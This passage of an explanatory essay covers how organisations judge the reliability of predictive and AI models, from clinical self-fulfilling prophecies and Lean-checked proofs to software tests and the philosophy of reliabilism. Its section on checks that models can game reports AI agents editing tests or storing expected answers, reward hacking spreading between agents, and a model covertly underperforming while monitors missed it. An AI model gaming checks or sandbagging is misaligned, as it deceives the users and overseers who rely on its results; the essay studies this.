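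The opposite effect is more dangerous. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

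The table adds invented numbers to their example, with 100 patients of each kind.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 60 (treated) | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40 (treated) | 20 (untreated) |
| Total alive at six months | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died, but the model's AUC has risen because the hospital now treats only one of the two groups, which widens the gap between their survival rates. A manager who saw only the AUC would conclude that introducing the model had gone well.

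Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that some models harm patients in this way while their AUC stays the same or improves. Their simulations produced such cases without assuming unusually strong treatment effects, and in some of them AUC rose by more than 0.1. A good score on past data, including in external validation, did not rule out this harm. The proof covers a deliberately simple situation, in which the hospital treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced, and the model relies on a single yes-or-no fact about the patient. It does not show how many hospitals have run into the problem.

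A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a hospital used to give nobody a preventive heart drug and now gives it to the patients a model rates as high-risk. If the drug works, those patients will have fewer heart attacks, which lowers the AUC by making their outcomes more like everyone else's. The hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model because of its lower score.

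The same paper shows that if a model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match what happens, both before and after doctors start to use it, then it has not improved any treatment decisions. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients for whom the change made no difference. Good calibration after a model is introduced is therefore not always reassuring when the model is meant to change what happens.

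*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a forecast of this kind could persist for years. Its example is ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and a model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that. Without ECMO, more of them die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them the treatment.

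Even a correct forecast can prevent people from learning what would have happened without it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction may change how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome itself. If a patient dies after doctors stop treatment because a model predicted death, the patient might have died anyway. Nobody can tell from the record whether continued treatment would have saved them.

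*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model learning from new records should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback but leave the model less data to learn from. The hospital would also need to know which decisions the model influenced, and few doctors record when a score changes their mind.

### Control groups, monitoring and gradual release

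A permanent control group solves several of these problems. If a company does not call a random 5% of flagged customers each month, their churn rate shows the model's real precision, and comparing it with the churn rate of the other flagged customers shows what the calls achieve. However, some customers in the control group will leave when a call would have kept them, and the method is slow. With 1,000 flagged customers a month, the control group grows by only 50, and the company would need more than a year to detect a fall in churn from 30% to 25%.

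Hospitals can randomise access to a model when they do not know whether it helps, although they cannot withhold a treatment they know works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Patients who share a doctor tend to have more similar outcomes, so such a trial needs more patients than the formula for the churn pilot gives.

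Where such a trial is impossible, the same researchers say that smaller clinical studies might be the next best option, and that monitoring changes in treatment and patients' outcomes may sometimes be worthwhile. They criticise plans from US and European medicines regulators because the plans concentrate on accuracy. Monitoring outcomes would reveal that fewer radiotherapy patients were surviving, but it still compares before and after, so a new drug or staffing change could hide the harm.

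Monitoring is also slow to detect rare failures. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a month and its failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. There is still about a 40% chance of seeing no more than one failure in the next month, which would look normal.

Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot programmes as a step between testing driverless cars and releasing them widely, with regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in. An organisation can plan such a release with the rule of three, which says that after n cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many cases, the organisation should be prepared for up to about 30 failures, or about six if it has twice as many. An organisation can expand a chatbot that recommends films tenfold at a time, but it should expand a system that sets drug doses much more slowly.

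Gradual release limits harm only if failures appear before the next stage begins. A lender that expands every month will have issued most of its bad loans before the first borrowers miss a payment. The results from each stage also apply to a single version of the model, so a company that retrains between stages starts each one with little evidence about the new version.

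## Checking each result instead of the model

A new version of a model has little track record, but this matters less if somebody can check each output before using it. Suppose a program gives 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633. Anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm this, whatever the program's record and however it found the answer.

Held-out tests, pilots and track records sample a model's past outputs. They may show that a model is right nine times in ten, but not whether its next output is right. Checking that output shows whether it is right if the check is complete, meaning that no wrong answer can pass it.

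If the check lets some wrong answers pass, the model's reliability matters again. The table shows, for two invented models, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, assuming that every correct output passes.

| Wrong outputs that pass the check | Model that is right 5% of the time | Model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 99% |
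| All (no check) | 5% | 90% |

A complete check stops users of the poor model from accepting wrong answers, but they need about 20 attempts to get each right one. If the check lets through one wrong answer in ten, about two-thirds of the answers they accept are wrong.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has the most complete checks. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Alpöge published no full written version, saying it would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026)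 reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The author of an ordinary proof can skip a step by calling it obvious. In Lean, every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The check does not depend on why anyone chose a step. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that, in theory, once the statement is correct, all that matters about its proof is that it exists.

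The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard first asked whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof. He then asked whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.

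The code also had to prove that exact statement, since its author could have changed a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines to make the proof easy. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in the proof. Finally, the proof had to work without exploiting a bug in the kernel. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

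Whether proof checkers can themselves be trusted became a more pressing question during 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but thought the checkers themselves needed proofs. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

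Claude therefore helped to build con-leche, one of the tools that people used to check Claude's proof. They did not take con-leche on trust, which would have been a serious weakness. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's official kernel had checked the proof of con-leche, and that older checkers by other programmers also accepted the Riemann proof. De Moura warns that con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the software used to build it. The proof about con-leche also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction, which most mathematicians accept in their ordinary work.

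Outsiders can seldom repeat a company's tests of its own model, but anyone could rerun the independent check done at the University of Waterloo, because Rubinstein (2026) published the scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Reading the statement

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the statement its writer meant to prove. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, makes this distinction and recommends the strictest checks for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

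Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ equals 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

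The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already had the definitions it needed. Xena contrasts it with the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of that theorem in 2026, and the definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

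A paper labelled "checked in Lean" may also come with code that does not prove everything the paper claims. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, so readers who assumed it did would be responsible for the mistake.

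Even when the theorem checked in Lean matches the written theorem, the two proofs may differ. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

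### A correct proof that few people understand

The brief sketch that Alpöge released with the code did not help much. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

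The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. Within the next five days, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. Rubinstein also used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to try to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but the version of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses without fully proving them.

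How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. Many published theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding why the hypothesis holds. Someone who wants to apply the proof's ideas to another problem needs an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof.

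But a readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

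### Software tests

Programmers can also prove that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. The engineers who built seL4, the core of an operating system, did this, and Langley cites their finding that the proof took about ten times as long as designing and writing the software. AI could greatly reduce that time. People spent about 20 work-years formally proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, while Hales reports that Anthropic's AI produced a much longer formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Somebody would still have to write the precise description, which most office software lacks.

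Most programmers use tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a shop asks an AI to write code that gives a discount to customers aged 65 or over, and tests it with customers aged 30 and 70. Code that wrongly starts the discount at 60 will pass both tests. Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and running them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Software tests therefore still rely on a sample, but the sample comes from the program the shop is about to use, so it is better evidence than the AI's record on other programs.

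Tests can also reject good work. Researchers use tests to score models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems from real projects. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when, for example, a test requires a specific error message that isn't in the task description. A company with such tests would throw away working code, or would push its programmers and models to write code that suits the tests instead of the customer.

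*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, set a broader standard by grading AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or will be difficult to change later. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the best model scored 49.1%. This standard is closer to what a company wants from its programmers, but it depends on judgement, and maintainers can disagree, as radiologists do about the same scan.

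### Wrong answer keys

Some checks compare an output with an answer an expert has already worked out. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, including several that were first marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

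As models improve, errors in the answer key will cause a larger share of the disagreements between the two. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the key is the source of about one disagreement in seven. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the key is the source of about two in three, so an organisation that automatically treats each disagreement as the model's error will usually be wrong.

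Re-examining disagreements corrects only some of the mistakes. If the expert and the model make the same error, the answer counts as right and nobody has a reason to look again. Checking a random sample of the agreements would find some of these cases, but would take experts more time.

### Checks that models can game

An AI agent that has to pass a test may find a way to pass without doing the task. A coding agent might edit the test, or write a program that stores the expected answers. The program then passes the test, and the user wrongly concludes that it works.

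Cheating can spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop the spread, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

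These were experiments, so the rates may be different in ordinary work. The results are still a problem for companies that check only a sample of what their agents produce. Agents that copy each other's cheats do not fail independently, so half a team may be cheating within days of a sample that found nothing wrong.

The communities checked the Riemann proof in Lean using an exported copy that could not run any code, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A company can similarly protect its tests from tampering by keeping them where agents cannot read or change them, and by running the finished program on a separate machine, but this does not add cases that the tests left out. A passed check also does not show that a model did its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks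 without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

### Decisions that nobody can check in time

Unlike a proof, a prediction does not contain everything needed to decide whether it is correct, because that depends on something that has not happened yet or that nobody has measured. When a churn model flags a customer, staff can confirm that the customer uses the service less than before, but not that the customer will leave. Lenders likewise have to wait for repayments. Doctors have to wait for a biopsy or later symptoms, and even those may not settle the diagnosis.

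Staff can catch some errors by checking the facts behind a prediction, but a model can make a wrong prediction from correct facts, so its reliability still matters.

Even when a complete check is possible, it may take too much computing power or staff time. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In an office, the main cost is usually staff time. If 5% of a model's outputs are wrong and each mistake costs $400, a complete check saves an average of $20 per output, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. Reading a long contract to check a one-page summary could easily cost more.

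The only complete way to check a loan refusal is to lend the money anyway and see whether the applicant repays it. A bank could do this for 50 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse. If 40% of them defaulted and each default cost $5,000, the bank would lose $100,000, minus the interest from the other 30. It would then know the true default rate among such applicants only to within about 14 percentage points.

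## The philosophical dispute over reliability and understanding

A bank cannot check its model by lending to everyone the model would refuse. For most refusals, the best justification the bank can give is that the model is usually right. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good enough reason to believe a particular result, and whether it is a good enough reason to act on one.

### Computational reliabilism

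In 2018, Durán and Formanek adapted the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism into what they called "computational reliabilism". Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, such as eyesight. People who see that a door is closed are justified in believing it, although few could explain how the brain turns light into that belief.

Goldman's theory requires the process behind a belief to be reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to know that it is. A loan officer who accepted a good model's scores without seeing any tests would be as justified as a colleague who had studied the results for years. Durán and Formanek also allow a scientist to believe a simulation's result without following its steps, but they require the scientist to be able to give reasons for thinking the simulation reliable and for trusting the checks behind that claim.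 They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

Of their four sources of such reasons, verification and validation are the strongest. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match measurements. Expert knowledge is weaker because experts can be idiosyncratic, though climate scientists, who have little data to validate against, depend on it heavily. A history of successes and failures shows which techniques have worked, but a technique that worked in one field can fail in another.

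The remaining source is robustness analysis, which means looking for results that very different models share. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other whole populations linked by travel. Both gave nearly the same date for the peak, which is a reason to believe it. The population model's estimate of the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher because the model assumed that people mix evenly. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they were trained on the same records.

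### A face classifier with an impressive score

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. The second is scientific practice, which covers whether the developers built sound concepts, theories and expertise into the algorithm. The third is social, and consists of debate, replication and testing by other researchers. Durán says reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

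Durán's main example of a high score without reliability is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán takes the network's AUC of 0.954 to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, not how many it classifies correctly.

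Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on the same photos with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, which suggests that the real labels were linked to something in the photos. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". In a 2017 reply to critics, they reported that the network's accuracy on the real labels held up when they changed its architecture and retrained it.

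Durán argues that none of this justifies believing that someone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws, and the causes of crime are partly social and economic. The network used only facial features and had no connection to research on either subject. It did well on technical performance, but there was no support for it from the other two types of indicator. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". It can still be useful if other researchers later test the results, as they would test a drug that an algorithm had suggested.

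The result is also doubtful on ordinary statistical grounds. About 40% of the photos showed "criminals", a far higher share than in the general population. Suppose the network were used on 100,000 people, including 1,000 criminals, and flagged 85% of the criminals and 10% of everyone else, which is consistent with its AUC. It would flag 850 criminals and 9,900 other people, so only about 8% of the people flagged would be criminals. The labels also recorded whom the authorities had convicted or wanted, which is not the same as who had committed a crime.

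Durán's conclusion is convincing, but the argument has a gap. If reliability only means being right most of the time, a face classifier that met this standard would be reliable, however poor the science behind it. The lack of scientific support would then be only a reason to expect its accuracy to collapse in wider use, and enough good tests could outweigh that reason. If scientific support is instead a separate requirement, then being right most of the time is not enough, as Durán's opponents argue. Durán does not settle how to weigh conflicting indicators.

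The theory also requires some explanation of the method, because a criminologist could not have objected to the network without knowing that it used only faces. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept this requirement. They want independent certifiers to assess systems for people who lack the expertise. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, important design choices and expected problems.

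### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine provides the best-known argument that success can justify using something nobody understands. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have also harmed patients by following convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. London concluded that careful testing is often a better guide than an explanation. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine a broader version of the comparison, in which standards for machine learning would follow those for bringing new treatments into clinical use.

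The comparison with drugs supports trusting opaque models that have passed similar tests. The Swedish breast-screening software went through a large randomised trial, but most models have only been tested on past data, and no regulator would approve a new drug on that basis alone. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a company may retrain its model every month.

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, argued in 2020 that interpretability is usually a means to ends such as finding errors or preventing discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve them. An employer who worries that a hiring model treats women unfairly can compare its scores for equally qualified men and women, without knowing how it calculates them. This works well when somebody already suspects a particular fault. It would not have helped with the pneumonia model, because nobody would have thought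 to test whether it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise another objection to tools that explain opaque models. Suppose a second program charts which inputs most influenced a skin-cancer classifier's result. The doctor now has to trust the second program, which may leave out important inputs or group them misleadingly. If the doctor cannot follow that program either, the opacity has only moved to the second program.

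The objection does not apply to models that people can read directly, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommended in 2019 for high-stakes decisions. If a hospital adds up points for age, pulse and a few other facts, it needs no second program to explain the total. Durán and Jongsma say that Rudin wants to exclude opaque models from sensitive fields such as medicine, and reply that this would give up much of what makes AI useful there. The loss would depend on the task. Some readable scores predict emergency patients' risks well, but a short list of points seems unlikely to find a tumour in a mammogram. A hospital can build both kinds of model and measure the difference before it decides.

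### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is not enough even for belief. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief and a normally good reason for it, but does not know the time, because the belief is true only by luck. Vandenburgh thinks users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

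The main example is a model that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers had taken the images of infected and healthy patients from different collections, which differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders. The model used this difference, so it did very well on test images from the same sources. It might even have worked fairly well in a hospital, but partly for a reason unrelated to the disease.

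To rule out such luck, Vandenburgh uses a condition philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Researchers can test for this by changing only the details that should not matter. In the Covid-19 case, researchers combined images of healthy lungs with the backgrounds of infected patients' X-rays, and the model did worse. They used an explanation tool to find which details to change, but the test itself was explicit verification.

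A model can be safe even if irrelevant details affect its calculations. Vandenburgh describes a model that reports whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant input that is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if the total is above 0.5. The total is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so the model is always right. An explanation tool would still correctly list y as affecting the calculation. An odd explanation is a reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that the model's answers are wrong.

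A reliabilist could reply that knowledge is too much to ask. A bank that treats a score as a 30% risk of default and charges interest to match does not need to know whether any one borrower will repay. Vandenburgh's standard fits better when an organisation treats a prediction as a fact about someone. This is like a court case in which one company runs 80% of a city's buses and nobody saw whose bus caused a crash. The company is probably responsible, but most people think it would be wrong to punish it on that evidence alone.

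### What doctors can do with reasons

Explanations may also be valuable because they help professionals think. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who plans one treatment while an AI recommends another. If the doctor can see that the AI took the patient's ethnicity into account, she can look into why, discover a genetic risk she had overlooked and change her mind. She might also find that the AI was wrong. Either way, she learns something she can use with later patients.

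If the AI is opaque, the doctor can only defer to it or overrule it. Suppose, as in the earlier example of an expert and a model, that she is right in 85% of yes-or-no cases and the AI in 95%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the AI will be right in 77% of those, so she will usually be wrong if she always overrules it. But if she always defers, she will act against her own judgement without knowing what, if anything, was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues consider a threat to her integrity.

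The choice between deferring to an unexplained tool and ignoring it is less difficult when a doctor can get more evidence. The lung specialists at Urbanside did not have to make that choice, because they could examine the spot the tool had marked. A doctor could also order another test or ask a colleague. Explanations matter most to this choice when there is no time for either, though the doctor may not have time to study an explanation.

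An explanation may also be useless. Lim and colleagues discuss a patient for whom an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, partly because he plays badminton. Nobody can tell whether badminton reflects something medically important or is an accident of the data. Lim and colleagues reply that developers should design explanations around medically relevant reasons and that hospitals should train doctors to use them. But if developers leave out the badminton, the explanation will no longer describe how the AI reached its result.

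The weakest part of the argument is the claim that explanations make doctors less likely to rely on AI too much. Lim and colleagues cite studies in which this happened, but say the results depended on the task and the type of explanation. In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Lim and colleagues consider explanations one reason to prefer a transparent model, rather than a necessity, and think a hospital should weigh that reason against any loss of accuracy.

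### Reliable for which cases?

Anyone who calls a model reliable has to say which cases the claim covers. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raised this difficulty long before it became a question about AI. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside. The process behind this belief could count as seeing, as identifying a tree by its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid object (the window). These processes are not equally reliable, so reliabilism cannot settle whether Smith's belief is justified until somebody chooses one.

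A person who applies for a loan also belongs to many classes. The table gives invented results for a 23-year-old self-employed applicant.

| Class of past applicants | Number | Share the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 93% |
| Under 25 | 800 | 88% |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 85% |
| Self-employed and under 25 | 20 | 60% |

The bank could truthfully quote any of these figures. The broad figure is precise but may not apply to this applicant. The last class resembles her most closely, but 12 right answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to 81%, a range too wide to be much use. If the bank narrows the class further by adding her town and trade, it may have no past cases left.

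Conee and Feldman insist that a solution must follow a general principle. Choosing a class case by case would let people pick whichever one gave the answer they already wanted. They conclude that the prospects of finding such a principle are "worse than bleak". Using the past cases most similar to the present one would still require somebody to decide what counts as similar. Vandenburgh points out that an X-ray can change a great deal pixel by pixel if the patient stands a few centimetres to one side, although nothing medically important has changed.

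Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one context but not in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. This shows that a hospital in Seoul could not rely on the system's record in the United States, though it does not prove that the system was wrong, since the doctors could have been.

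A single disaster can also reveal that a system's record of success covered the wrong cases. The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. But the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. Paul Humphreys argued that one error can be serious enough to end trust in a system even if it hardly changes the system's success rate.

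Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that people should first find out whether such an error was random. If the algorithm repeats the error when rerun under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic. Rerunning can identify a passing hardware fault, but it is little help with most trained models, which always give the same output for the same input. Durán's other proposal, to attach conditions to the claim of reliability, is more useful. For example, a face-recognition system might count as reliable only for people who are not wearing masks.

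Schmidt and Blatt add the user to those conditions. They discuss a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A developer who knows the robot's limits will treat the label with caution, while a new user may take it as certain. The same output can therefore give one person a well-founded belief and another a badly founded one. They also argue that the required success rate should rise with the possible harm, and that error rates for particular social groups matter as well as the average error rate.

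This suggests what a bank could do while the philosophical problem remains unsolved. The bank could decide, before it sees the results, which groups to measure and how accurate the model must be for each. It could then have an experienced employee assess applicants from groups too small to measure. The employee may be no more accurate than the model, but can ask the applicants questions.

### Does a refused applicant deserve a reason?

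In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept much of the case for reliability. They compare an opaque model to an expert birdwatcher who recognises a rare bird at a glance but cannot say exactly how. A novice who guesses the same name is also right, but only the expert's belief is justified. If a well-trained model identifies birds as reliably as the expert, people are justified in believing its answers too. Smart and colleagues therefore think many demands for explanation are misplaced.

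They also say that people who use opaque models implicitly adopt reliabilism, because no other justification is available to them. They infer this from how widely organisations use such models, but the field studies suggest that people's reasons are more mixed. DeltaTribe's analysts called their results useful because the feature list looked familiar, and other staff deferred to senior colleagues, so neither group was judging how often the model was right.

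Smart and colleagues depart from reliabilism when a decision can seriously harm someone, as when a court uses a risk score to keep a prisoner in jail. They argue that such a decision also needs moral justification, which means that the person must be able to challenge it and somebody must answer for it. A score may correctly describe how often 10,000 similar prisoners are arrested again, but the prisoner cannot add circumstances to the model's inputs that make this case different. Smart and colleagues call for a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model, though they do not describe one in detail.

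Durán and Jongsma agree that reliable results are not enough to justify what a doctor does, because the doctor and patient still have to decide what would be desirable. The two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that testing can justify a belief and that a decision about a person needs something more. They still disagree about whether that something more must include the reasons behind the model's output.

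A reliabilist could say that an applicant who is refused a loan has no complaint if the model is usually right. But a model that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the people it refuses. The invented loan model in the first section was right about 93% of borrowers, yet if the bank had refused the 100 people the model flagged, it would have turned away 60 who would have repaid.

Even if most refusals were correct, reasons would help people find the mistakes. Durán describes a patient whom the NarxCare system wrongly flagged for drug misuse because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as her own. More accuracy tests on other patients would not have corrected her record. She could have spotted the mistake at once if someone had told her which prescriptions had raised her score.

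A reliabilist can reply that human loan officers also act on impressions they cannot fully explain, and that the reasons they give may not be the real ones. The reliabilist could add that explanation tools can be wrong too, and an applicant who acts on a false reason may be worse off than one who receives none. Giving reasons could also mean refusing loans to more people who would have repaid them. For example, if a readable model caught as many defaulters as the opaque one but wrongly flagged 75 good borrowers in every 1,000 instead of 60, the lender would refuse 15 more good borrowers in every 1,000 in order to give everyone it refused a clear reason.

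The last reply is the strongest, but only if the difference in accuracy is real, and Rudin would expect the bank to prove it. The comparison with loan officers partly undermines the reliabilist's case, because a customer can argue with an officer and a manager can overrule one. Making a model readable does not by itself allow people to challenge or overrule its decisions. A rule that refuses everyone with savings below $5,000 is clear, but it is no better than a neural network at accounting for an applicant's circumstances.

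An applicant therefore has a good claim to a reason even from a bank whose model is usually right, and in some cases the law already supports it. The claim does not require the bank to follow every step of the model's calculation. The bank could show applicants the information it used, let them correct it and give an employee the power to change the decision. However, the reason it gives has to be the real one. Lim and colleagues warn that a language model could write a convincing justification for almost any decision, whether or not it reflected how the decision was made. If the bank blames an applicant's low income when the score actually fell because of a debt mistakenly recorded under her name, she may spend a year trying to earn more and be refused again.
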